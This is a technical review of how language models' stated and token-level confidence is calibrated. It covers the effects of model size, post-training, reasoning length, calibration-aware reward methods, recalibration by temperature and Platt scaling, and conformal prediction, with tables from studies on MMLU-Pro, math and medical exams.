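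AUROC is a better test of whether larger models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, because answering more questions correctly does not by itself raise it. On MMLU-Pro, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.60 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.71 for the 405B model, and from 0.51 to 0.72 between the 1B and 27B versions of Gemma 3. Size made little difference to this AUROC on medical exams. One possible reason is that MMLU-Pro covers subjects from law to physics, and a larger model's confidence may better reflect which subjects it is weak in. That would help less on an exam in a single field.

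In the Qwen3 family, the benefit depended on the signal:

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, sample agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.526 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.584 | 0.698 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.691 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.712 | 0.734 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.704 | 0.768 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.689 | 0.817 |

Stated confidence stopped improving at 8B parameters and then got slightly worse, while agreement among repeated answers kept improving up to 32B. The largest model's repeated answers contained information about its errors that its stated confidence did not. A larger model therefore helps software that samples several answers per question more than it helps a user who reads one stated number.

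Tao and colleagues also had another model rate the hedging in each reply, such as "probably" or "might". These ratings gave the smallest Qwen3 model a higher AUROC (0.763) than the largest (0.705). Small models often failed to follow the instructions, and the rating model tended to score such replies as uncertain. Many of those replies were also wrong, which raised the AUROC, so the higher figure does not mean that the smallest model recognized its errors better.

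"Larger" can be ambiguous. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, while Qwen3-32B uses all of its parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B was less accurate (66% against 70%) and had a higher ECE for stated confidence (0.264 against 0.228), but it also had a higher AUROC (0.733 against 0.689). Parameter count is therefore an imperfect guide to calibration even within a family, though one pair of models is not enough to establish that the design caused the difference.

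Shen's results show less benefit from size than those on MMLU-Pro. AUROC was close to 0.5 for models below 2B parameters, and no model exceeded 0.66. Gemma 3 12B got 89% of the ARC-Challenge questions right with an ECE of only 0.068, but its AUROC was 0.509, barely better than chance.

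## What training and longer reasoning do to confidence

Models of similar size or accuracy can state very different levels of confidence, seemingly mainly because their developers trained them differently. Base models, which only predict text, are often well calibrated. Post-training tends to make models more confident, but it also makes them more accurate. Calibration error can therefore fall even as confidence becomes less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

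### Why text prediction favors calibration

A base model learns by assigning a probability to each piece of its training text. Its loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the loss is large when the probability is low. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why minimizing this loss should also calibrate sample agreement, the share of sampled answers that match the most common one, even though confidence is not an explicit training target. They sample 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1, group them by meaning, and mark the most common answer as right or wrong.

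Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right on only 60% of the questions. The probability of the correct text is the probability of its group (the most common answer, or any other answer) multiplied by the probability of the text within that group. The loss therefore splits into two parts, and the part for the choice of group averages

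$$-(0.6 \ln 0.7 + 0.4 \ln 0.3) = 0.696$$

If the model lowers its confidence from 70% to 60%, this becomes

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) = 0.673$$

Correcting overconfidence lowers the part of the loss that comes from miscalibration and leaves the rest unchanged, so the total loss falls. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when it cannot reduce its loss by raising or lowering its confidence based on how confident it already is.

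The proof does not guarantee that training will find such a correction. For that, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training leaves no easy improvements unused and that this correction is easy to make. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" a less likely answer, it has to adjust the probability of its first token. It can do this only if it can predict from the question alone how often it will answer "Paris". They have only partial proofs of these two steps, so their case depends heavily on experiments. The theory also covers only questions that resemble the training text. They expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, because that benchmark's wrong answers are common human misconceptions.

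Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models from several families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems (grade-school and competition level) and two sets of factual questions. When base models answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, nearly all were well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, which the researchers used as a stand-in for scale.

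This differs from the Pythia results, in which ECE fell as base models grew. Zhu and colleagues measured the token probability of the answer on multiple-choice questions, and Nakkiran and colleagues note that earlier evidence for an effect of size in base models concerns that measure. When confidence is measured by how often sampled answers agree, a small base model can be as well calibrated as a large one. It gets more questions wrong, but its answers also vary more, which lowers its measured confidence.

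The theory may also explain why the calibration of the image classifiers of 2017 got worse as they grew. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, developers of image classifiers often keep training to reduce errors even while the loss on new images rises. Developers of language models monitor the loss on new text and stop training before it rises.

A calibrated base model still makes errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model can reflect this uncertainty by spreading probability over many dates, but a user shown only one date cannot see it.

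### How post-training and step-by-step reasoning change base models

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave early evidence that post-training can harm calibration. Its plots, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The base model's token probabilities matched its accuracy well, but the match was weaker after post-training.

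Nakkiran and colleagues predict this, because their argument applies only to training that uses the logarithmic loss. Instruction tuning on example replies uses that loss, but reinforcement learning does not. Neither does direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor replies that a judge preferred. The team compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with instruction tuning only, and one with instruction tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This is only one family of models, but all three versions have the same size and base model, so the difference must come from post-training. Across the wider set of tests, many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.

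Step-by-step reasoning also disrupts calibration, because a model that has to work through a problem usually can't predict its final answer before it starts. To test this explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's answers from the question alone. The models whose answers were easy to predict this way were also better calibrated.

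Reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 samples were wrong, so agreement among them was well below 100%. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on the grade-school problems, but overconfident on the competition problems. Reasoning before answering is therefore not enough to cause overconfidence.

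### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace confident errors to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests, including MMLU-Pro and the hardest problems in MATH, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

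They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive only if *p*, the model's probability of being right, is greater than the threshold *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure should decline to answer. *Nature* published a version of this argument in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

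The argument assumes that developers optimize their models for these scores, or for training rewards that work the same way. That is plausible, since reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives credit only for right final answers. The argument explains well why models answer questions they should decline. It explains less well why they state 95% confidence in those answers, because a test that counts only right answers neither rewards nor punishes overconfidence. A model that guesses gets the same score whether it reports 20% or 95% confidence.

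Size plays little part in this explanation. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, calls it a common misconception that only larger models can avoid hallucinations, since a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

### Reinforcement learning that concentrates probability

Ma and colleagues measured what reinforcement learning does to confidence during training. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With *m* as the mean reward in the group and *σ* as the standard deviation, each solution gets the score

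$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma}$$

Training makes solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two of eight solutions are right, the mean *m* is 0.25 and the standard deviation *σ* is 0.43, so each right solution scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics problems for about 120 steps, with its reasoning mode off, and tracked its confidence on the 2024 AIME. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The confidence measure is probably token probability, because the overconfidence figures reported with it match their token-probability results. Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show how reinforcement learning affects a base model, only the effect of adding more.

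They argue that the model will settle on a single solution because the reward is highest when it puts all its probability on correct solutions. This assumes that nothing in the training rewards variety. Even then, the claim is too strong, because a model that splits its probability equally between two correct solutions also earns the full reward.

Concentrating probability on a correct solution is not overconfidence, but it can lead to overconfidence on new questions. Ma and colleagues argue that a small change to a problem barely changes the model's probabilities but can make its usual solution wrong. The model then gives a wrong answer with nearly the same confidence.

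### Imitating a teacher that has seen the answer

Zhang and colleagues suggest why their self-distilled Qwen3 models state near-100% confidence. The student copy of the model learns to match the probabilities of the teacher copy, which has seen a solution, at every token, including those that state confidence at the end.

Suppose a student model can solve a problem half the time, and its teacher can solve it 95% of the time because the teacher has the solution. The teacher may be right to state 95% confidence. If the student learns to state the same confidence without having the solution, it will be 45 percentage points overconfident.

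This argument assumes that the extra material raises the teacher's success rate, that training covers the confidence statement, and that the student gains more confidence than skill. If the student became as accurate as the teacher, the confidence it copied would be correct. The argument also does not apply when a student learns from a stronger model's ordinary answers, written without access to the solution.

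### Higher confidence with lower calibration error

These explanations seem to conflict with the AIME results of Zeng and colleagues, in which reasoning training greatly reduced ECE. Most of the conflict disappears when accuracy and confidence are considered separately. Here are Ma and colleagues' results for stated confidence before and after GRPO:

| Problem set | Accuracy | Highest possible mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
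|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 82.8% → 88.0% | 94.3% → 98.5% | 0.115 → 0.105 | 0.566 → 0.475 |
| AMC 2023 | 61.8% → 72.0% | 98.8% → 99.7% | 0.370 → 0.277 | 0.567 → 0.519 |
| AMC 2024 | 43.3% → 58.9% | 92.5% → 95.9% | 0.492 → 0.370 | 0.627 → 0.544 |
| AIME 2024 | 25.8% → 40.0% | 79.2% → 91.5% | 0.534 → 0.515 | 0.674 → 0.556 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.3% → 28.3% | 84.8% → 87.6% | 0.665 → 0.593 | 0.612 → 0.568 |

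The highest possible mean confidence is again accuracy plus ECE. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose by 14 points and this maximum rose by 12, so ECE fell by only 2 points. On all five sets, the model's accuracy rose, while its ECE and AUROC fell.

Judged by ECE alone, reinforcement learning improved the model's stated confidence. But the AUROC of that confidence on MATH-500 was slightly below chance after training, so checking the answers with the lowest stated confidence would have found no more errors than checking at random. Token probability remained useful, although its AUROC also fell, from 0.796 to 0.749 averaged over the five sets, while its ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248.

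Self-distillation had a similar effect on calibration. Zhang and colleagues applied two versions of it to Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B, and tested each on science questions and on tool use (choosing and calling software functions). Mean confidence rose in all eight comparisons. In their figures, accuracy rose more, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank every time, although they write that it widened. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, one version raised mean confidence from 0.897 to 0.972 and reduced the gap from 59 points to 48.

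AUROC rose along with accuracy in Zeng and colleagues' results but fell in Ma and colleagues' results. Zeng and colleagues' reasoning models write long solutions, and doubts that come up in them may inform the confidence the models state. Ma and colleagues' model answered with its reasoning mode off. This could explain the different results, but neither study tested this explanation.

### Models of the same size with different training

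Comparing models of equal size shows how much training can matter. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) asked open models 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients who had undergone screening, diagnosis or treatment for breast cancer. A typical question was whether a tumor was in the left or the right breast. To measure confidence, they averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer option and converted the averages into probabilities that add up to 1.

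| Model | Accuracy | Confidence gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7% | −0.123 | 0.123 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0% | +0.038 | 0.039 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.1% | +0.023 | 0.045 |
| MedGemma 27B | 93.7% | −0.193 | 0.193 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.5% | +0.114 | 0.238 |
| MedGemma 4B | 73.9% | −0.007 | 0.156 |

Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have almost the same accuracy, but the older model's ECE was three times as high. Llama 3.1 70B and MedGemma 27B were both underconfident, so a high ECE in this table does not always mean overconfidence. Llama 3.1 8B was also underconfident, with an ECE of 0.186. ECE fell more between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B (0.084) than between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B (0.063).

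Google's medical training lowered confidence by 22 points at 27B and 11 points at 4B, but whether this improved calibration depended on the questions. On the Spanish residency exams, MedGemma 27B was also less confident than the original Gemma, and its ECE was lower because the original was very overconfident. On the Finnish records, the original 27B model was already close to calibrated, so lowering its confidence made calibration worse.

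Saukkoriipi and colleagues' method of calculating confidence may exaggerate the underconfidence. Averaging over tokens brings the scores of long options closer together, which spreads probability more evenly among them. But this applies to every model in the table, so it does not easily explain the differences between models of the same size.

### The effect of longer reasoning

Users can limit how many tokens some models use for reasoning. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) varied this limit for Gemini 2.5 Flash from zero to 24,576 tokens. They gave the model 300 statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports and had it classify the experts' confidence in each as low, medium, high or very high. In a second test, they had it classify how certain experts are that various substances and exposures cause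 cancer.

The model's average rating of the climate statements was 6% too high with no reasoning and 21% too high with 384 tokens of reasoning. On the cancer hazards, the excess rose from 16% to 36% with 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0%, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the largest token budget. On the cancer hazards, reasoning lowered accuracy from the start.

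This is weak evidence about overconfidence on exams, because the model was estimating the experts' certainty, not its own chance of being right. It could overestimate how sure climate scientists are and still report suitably low confidence in that estimate. The study also varied the budget for only one model, from 2025. The results suggest that more reasoning can't replace missing information. With web search, the model's accuracy on the climate statements was 88.3%, although it may simply have found the IPCC's own ratings.

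In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested four open vision-language models on photographs, diagrams and visual mathematics problems, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning often made the answers more accurate but made token probability worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The effect was stronger in a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason than in one only instructed to reason.

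The cause seems to be the same as in text models, because the token probability of the final answer is conditional on the reasoning before it. In one case, a model answered 3 inches when the correct length was 2. Its probability for "3" rose sharply as its reasoning approached that answer, and ended higher than it had been without any reasoning. On average, longer reasoning came with lower confidence, so length itself was not the cause.

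Sample agreement remained a reliable measure of confidence under reasoning and often improved, because each sample contains its own chain of reasoning and can reach a different conclusion. Welch and colleagues found mixed results when they asked the models whether their answers were correct. They also cite Yoon and colleagues, who found that slow, careful reasoning improved the calibration of stated confidence in text-only models. Longer reasoning clearly makes the token probability of the final answer a worse measure of confidence, but the evidence on stated confidence is conflicting.

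### Training methods that reward honest confidence

If the usual rewards ignore confidence, an obvious remedy is to reward it. Damani and colleagues did this in 2025 with a method called RLCR, which subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward. With the outcome *y* and the stated confidence *c*, the reward is

$$y - (c - y)^2$$

For an answer with a chance *μ* of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence *c* equal to *μ*. That maximum is *μ*², so an answer with an 80% chance earns at most 0.64 on average, and one with a 50% chance earns at most 0.25. The model therefore has no incentive to choose worse answers that are easier to judge.

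Ma and colleagues argue that training a model for accuracy and calibration together reduces accuracy. Lowering an overconfident model's average confidence makes its high-confidence solutions less likely, and those solutions are right more often than the others. The researchers prove that the two goals conflict in this case. However, their formula for the calibration goal treats accuracy as fixed, even though better answers also bring accuracy closer to confidence. With a squared-error penalty, including this effect removes the conflict whenever confidence varies less between solutions than correctness does.

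DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization) trains accuracy and calibration separately. The model writes its solution and then its confidence. The reward for a right answer affects only the solution's tokens, and a second reward affects only the tokens of the confidence statement. This second reward is higher the closer the stated confidence is to a target, which is a weighted average of the success rate across the group of solutions and the outcome of the solution itself (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If two of eight solutions are right and the weights are equal, the target is 0.625 for a right solution and 0.125 for a wrong one.

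Ma and colleagues' proof that this produces calibrated confidence assumes a proper scoring rule, but DCPO uses the absolute distance from the target, which is not one. In the example, a model that could not tell its right solutions from its wrong ones would do best to state 12.5%, although 25% of its solutions are right. Their experiments are better support for the method than the proof is. All the models in this comparison started from Qwen3-8B and stated their confidence as a number:

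| Training | Accuracy, five sets | ECE, five sets | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | ECE, AIME 2024 | AUROC, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 40.0% | 0.515 | 0.556 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 32.8% | 0.224 | 0.823 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 41.6% | 0.188 | 0.914 |

DCPO and RLCR both reduced average ECE by nearly two-thirds. DCPO did not lower accuracy, even compared with a GRPO model that did not have to state its confidence and got 60.4% right. RLCR was about 1 point less accurate than the GRPO model in the table, and 4 points less accurate than the one that did not have to state its confidence.

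The evidence that RLCR lowers accuracy in mathematics is weak. Compared with the GRPO model that also output its confidence, RLCR was more accurate on MATH-500 and both AMC sets. It was less accurate only on the two AIME sets, and the 7-point gap on AIME 2024 is about two problems. Still, separating the two rewards seems to help. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258.

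Zhang and colleagues correct self-distillation in a similar way with CaOPD (calibration-aware on-policy distillation). The student first attempts each training problem several times without help, and a program checks the answers. If three of eight attempts are right, CaOPD replaces the student's stated confidence with 0.375, both in the student's answer and in the material the teacher sees. The student still learns the solution from the teacher, but it learns its confidence from its own success rate. The method needs problems with checkable answers, and about eight attempts per problem were enough. After training, the model states its confidence in a single reply, without repeated attempts.

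The next table compares accuracy, with ECE in brackets. SDPO is the version of self-distillation that CaOPD modifies here.

| Model and task | GRPO | RLCR | SDPO | CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 74.5% (0.169) | 65.8% (0.143) | 80.6% (0.157) | 80.3% (0.141) |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 65.7% (0.304) | 61.9% (0.175) | 66.2% (0.298) | 70.9% (0.133) |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 59.7% (0.353) | 53.4% (0.229) | 63.0% (0.286) | 64.0% (0.241) |
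| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 68.4% (0.286) | 60.6% (0.214) | 68.0% (0.314) | 67.6% (0.180) |

Compared with SDPO, CaOPD lowered ECE in all four cases and reduced accuracy by at most 0.4 points. RLCR also lowered ECE compared with GRPO, but it reduced accuracy by between 4 and 9 points. This is stronger evidence of a trade-off than the mathematics results provide. However, both estimates of RLCR's accuracy loss come from the developers of competing methods, who had less reason to find its best settings.

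When Zhang and colleagues applied CaOPD to the other version of self-distillation, Qwen3-8B's gap on tool use shrank from 32 points to less than 1. But the model's ECE was still 0.228, so it remained overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others.

The correction also carries over only partly to new subjects. After training on tool use with CaOPD, Qwen3-8B had an expected calibration error of 0.358 on chemistry questions, compared with 0.599 after ordinary self-distillation. Further training on chemistry with CaOPD lowered the error to 0.126. Neither group of researchers tested its method on medical questions, so a developer who wanted calibrated confidence in medicine would probably need to include medical questions with checkable answers in the training.

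## Correcting confidence after training

A hospital or software company that uses someone else's model usually can't retrain it to give accurate confidence scores, but it can correct the scores afterward. This correction, called recalibration, converts each score into a new one using a formula fitted on questions with known answers, and leaves the model and its answers unchanged.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

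The most common formulas work with log-odds. A confidence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94. In general,

$$\text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

This is zero at a confidence of 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number *T*, the temperature, and converts the result back into a probability:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

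At a temperature of 2, log-odds of 2.94 become 1.47, so a confidence of 0.95 becomes about 0.81. A confidence of 0.60 becomes 0.55. Temperatures above 1 move confidence toward 0.5, and temperatures below 1 move it away. (The sampling temperature is a separate setting.)

Platt scaling has two adjustable numbers:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(c) + b\bigr)$$

Here *a* has the same effect as 1/*T*, and *b* raises or lowers every score. A program usually chooses the values of *a* and *b* that make the known right and wrong answers most probable.

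In the invented exam used earlier, a model gave 60 answers at 95% confidence, 85% of them right, and 40 answers at 85% confidence, 60% of them right. A temperature of 2 lowers the two confidence levels to 81% and 70%, which cuts ECE from 0.16 to 0.06. Platt scaling with *a* = 1.10 and *b* = −1.50 lowers the original levels to 85% and 60%, which match the two accuracies, so ECE falls to zero.

Isotonic regression is more flexible because it doesn't assume a particular curve. It fits a step function that never decreases as the original confidence rises.

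All three methods can greatly reduce calibration error on questions like those used for fitting. In Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Llama 3.1 8B solved 35% of the problems in GSMHard, a harder version of the grade-school mathematics set GSM8K. The average token probability of its final answers had an ECE of 0.622. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.091 and isotonic regression to 0.064. Fifty labeled problems were enough for much of the improvement. Easier sets needed more because a small random sample from them contains few errors from which to estimate overconfidence.

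### Where a single temperature fails

Temperature scaling cannot move a confidence score from one side of 0.5 to the other. If a score is above 0.5, its log-odds are positive, and dividing them by any positive temperature leaves them positive. Shen uses this to prove a limit on how far temperature scaling can reduce ECE. Suppose a model's stated confidence is above 0.5 for every answer, but only 30% of its answers are right. After temperature scaling, its mean confidence is still above 0.5, so it exceeds accuracy by more than 0.2. ECE is at least as large as this gap, so it also stays above 0.2 at any temperature.

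Many small models are in this position. Shen fitted each correction on 200 questions and tested it on the rest, for eleven models and two question sets, which makes 22 model-task pairs. In eight pairs, the best temperature was at the top of the permitted range, 100. These are six of the 22 pairs:

| Model and question set | Accuracy | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
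| Gemma 3 1B, ARC-Challenge | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.477 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.519 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ARC-Challenge | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.629 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.655 |

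For Qwen2.5-0.5B on TruthfulQA, the proof gives a minimum ECE of 0.276, and temperature scaling reached 0.283. By the published figures, three of the eight model-dataset pairs were 1.5 to 3 percentage points above their minimum, although Shen writes that all eight came within one point.

Platt scaling does not have this limit, because a negative *b* can push scores below 0.5. It reduced the ECE of Gemma 3 1B from 0.687 to 0.030. There are small exceptions to Shen's claims that Platt scaling improved calibration in every case and always did better than temperature scaling. Temperature scaling did better in six pairs, though never by more than 0.02. Qwen2.5-14B's ECE on ARC-Challenge rose from 0.023 to 0.033 with either method. That model was already close to calibrated, and a correction fitted on 200 questions has some chance error.

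### Why the order of the answers stays the same

Platt scaling lowered Gemma 3 12B's ECE on ARC-Challenge to 0.051 but left its AUROC at 0.509. Shen proves that no recalibration of this kind could have raised the AUROC.

The proof applies to any strictly increasing correction, meaning one that always gives a higher score to the answer that had the higher score before. AUROC depends only on how answers rank by confidence. A strictly increasing correction preserves that ranking, including ties, so it cannot change AUROC.

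The same reasoning applies to thresholds. Suppose that a hospital scales confidence scores at a temperature of 2, then accepts every answer with a corrected confidence of at least 0.81. Those are the answers with an original confidence of at least 0.95. Every threshold on the corrected scores has an equivalent on the original ones that accepts the same answers, including the same errors. The hospital can use recalibration to estimate the error rate at a threshold, but not to get a better selection of answers.

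In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted a temperature to the confidence that a model trained with verifiable rewards stated on MedQA. The best temperature was extreme, at about 47.9. It compressed confidence scores of 50% to 100% into a range of 50% to 62%, so an answer given at 95% came out at 52%. The curve relating the error rate to the share of questions answered did not change.

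Real corrections sometimes don't meet the proof's conditions. Isotonic regression is not strictly increasing, because it can give the same score to answers with different original confidence. In Shen's experiment, it merged about 20 distinct confidence levels into five on average, and into one in the worst cases, which leaves fewer thresholds to choose from. Platt scaling preserves the order of the answers only if *a* is positive, and reverses it if *a* is negative. It was positive in all of Shen's 22 pairs, but Ma, Schell and colleagues report a value of −0.30 for Qwen3-4B on one set of easy word problems, where the model was 94% accurate.

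Improving the order takes extra information, such as the hallucination score that Byun and colleagues added for medical images.

### Medical questions in English and Arabic

One temperature can be enough, even for a model with low accuracy, if it applies to the probabilities of all the answer options instead of to a single stated number. With $p_k$ as the original probability of option *k*, the corrected probability is

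$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. At a temperature of 2, its confidence in the top option falls to 0.72, and at a temperature of 10 it falls to 0.34. As the temperature rises, confidence approaches 0.25, the accuracy of a random guess.

In November 2026, Mariya applied this form of temperature scaling to Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B, a version of Llama 2 extended for Arabic, using 2,816 English questions from MedMCQA and 4,927 Arabic questions from MedAraBench. The models' uncorrected ECE was between 0.242 and 0.486, and scaling with a single temperature reduced it by 82% to 93%.

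| Model and language | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | Temperature | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 56.1% | 0.386 | 0.068 | 8.7 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | 43.0% | 0.486 | 0.035 | 10.9 | 0.65 |
| Jais-adapted-7B, English | 36.9% | 0.242 | 0.042 | 3.4 | 0.60 |
| Jais-adapted-7B, Arabic | 30.8% | 0.309 | 0.042 | 5.7 | 0.58 |

Qwen needed high temperatures because its probabilities were extreme. It was more than 99% confident in 69% of its English answers, but only 66% of those were right. The English and Arabic questions come from different exams, so the results do not show whether language itself affects calibration.

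The Arabic-centered model's low ECE after correction makes its confidence scores look more useful than they are. The ECE was low because the model reported nearly the same confidence every time, and that confidence was close to its overall accuracy. On the Arabic questions, 98% of its corrected scores fell into two bins with mean confidence of 0.27 and 0.33, and its accuracy was 31%. Even on the 20% of Arabic questions where it was most confident, it got 54% wrong. Qwen got 10% wrong on the 20% of English questions where it was most confident.

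With several options, temperature scaling can slightly change how answers to different questions rank by confidence, because the scaled confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. For example, a confidence of 0.60 with the rest divided equally among three options falls to 0.41 at a temperature of 2. A confidence of 0.55 with a second option at 0.43 falls only to 0.46 and now ranks higher. Mariya avoided this by ranking answers by the margin between the log-probabilities of the top two options, which a temperature shrinks by the same factor on every question.

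### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of options instead of one answer with a confidence score. The user chooses how often the set must contain the right option, for example 90% of the time. This rate is called coverage, and it differs from the share of questions that a model answers itself.

In Mariya's version, a program scores each question in a calibration sample as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. With 99 calibration questions and a target of 90%, the program takes the 90th smallest score as its cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.93, the set for a new question contains every option with a probability of at least 0.07. If the model gives four options probabilities of 0.80, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, the set contains the first two.

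The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are put in order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the right option. This holds even if the model is poorly calibrated or inaccurate.

A poor model meets the target by returning large sets. In Mariya's study, the sets contained the right option within 0.6 percentage points of the target rate in every setting. With a 90% target and temperature-scaled probabilities, the sets looked like this:

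| Model and language | Average share of options in the set | Sets with every option | Sets with one option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 63% | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | 78% | 40% | 5% |
| Jais-adapted-7B, English | 86% | 55% | 1% |
| Jais-adapted-7B, Arabic | 89% | 67% | 0.2% |

Sets like these have little practical use. A doctor learns nothing from receiving all four options and can rule out only one after receiving three. Picking 90% of the options at random would give 90% coverage, and Jais-adapted-7B's Arabic sets were barely smaller than that.

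The guarantee also holds only on average across all questions. When Qwen returned a single option, the case where a doctor would most want to rely on it, that option was right 87% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic. Coverage was well below the target in some subjects, including microbiology in English (81%) and surgery in Arabic (78%).

Stronger models return much smaller sets. Testoni and Calixto tested three 70B models on clinical questions with a 90% coverage target. DeepSeek-R1-70B reached 93.8% coverage with an average of 1.18 options per set, and OpenBioLLM-70B reached 90.1% with 1.40. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 1.08 options, but its coverage was only 85.5%. They attribute this shortfall to overconfidence and to poor generalization from the calibration questions to the test questions. The second explanation is more plausible, because the coverage guarantee holds even for an overconfident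 model.

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) also found that less accurate models generally had larger sets, both on MedQA and on a private collection of clinical questions. When they removed key details from the questions, the sets grew only a little, even though human annotators judged that declining to answer was the right response to 78% of the altered questions they reviewed. Adding an option to abstain enlarged the sets much more, but part of that growth may reflect the extra option itself. Set size therefore seems to be a weak sign that a question lacks essential information.

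### Correction without labeled questions

All these methods need questions with known answers, and in medicine experts have to supply them. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need known answers. It adjusts the post-trained model's option probabilities to resemble those of the base model, which is usually better calibrated.

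Both models first answer the same unlabeled questions. A program discards every question on which they choose different options. On the remaining questions, it looks for the temperature that brings the two sets of probabilities closest together. If $p_i$ is the base model's probability for option *i* and $q_i(T)$ is the post-trained model's probability at temperature *T*, it minimizes the average of

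$$\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i(T)}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

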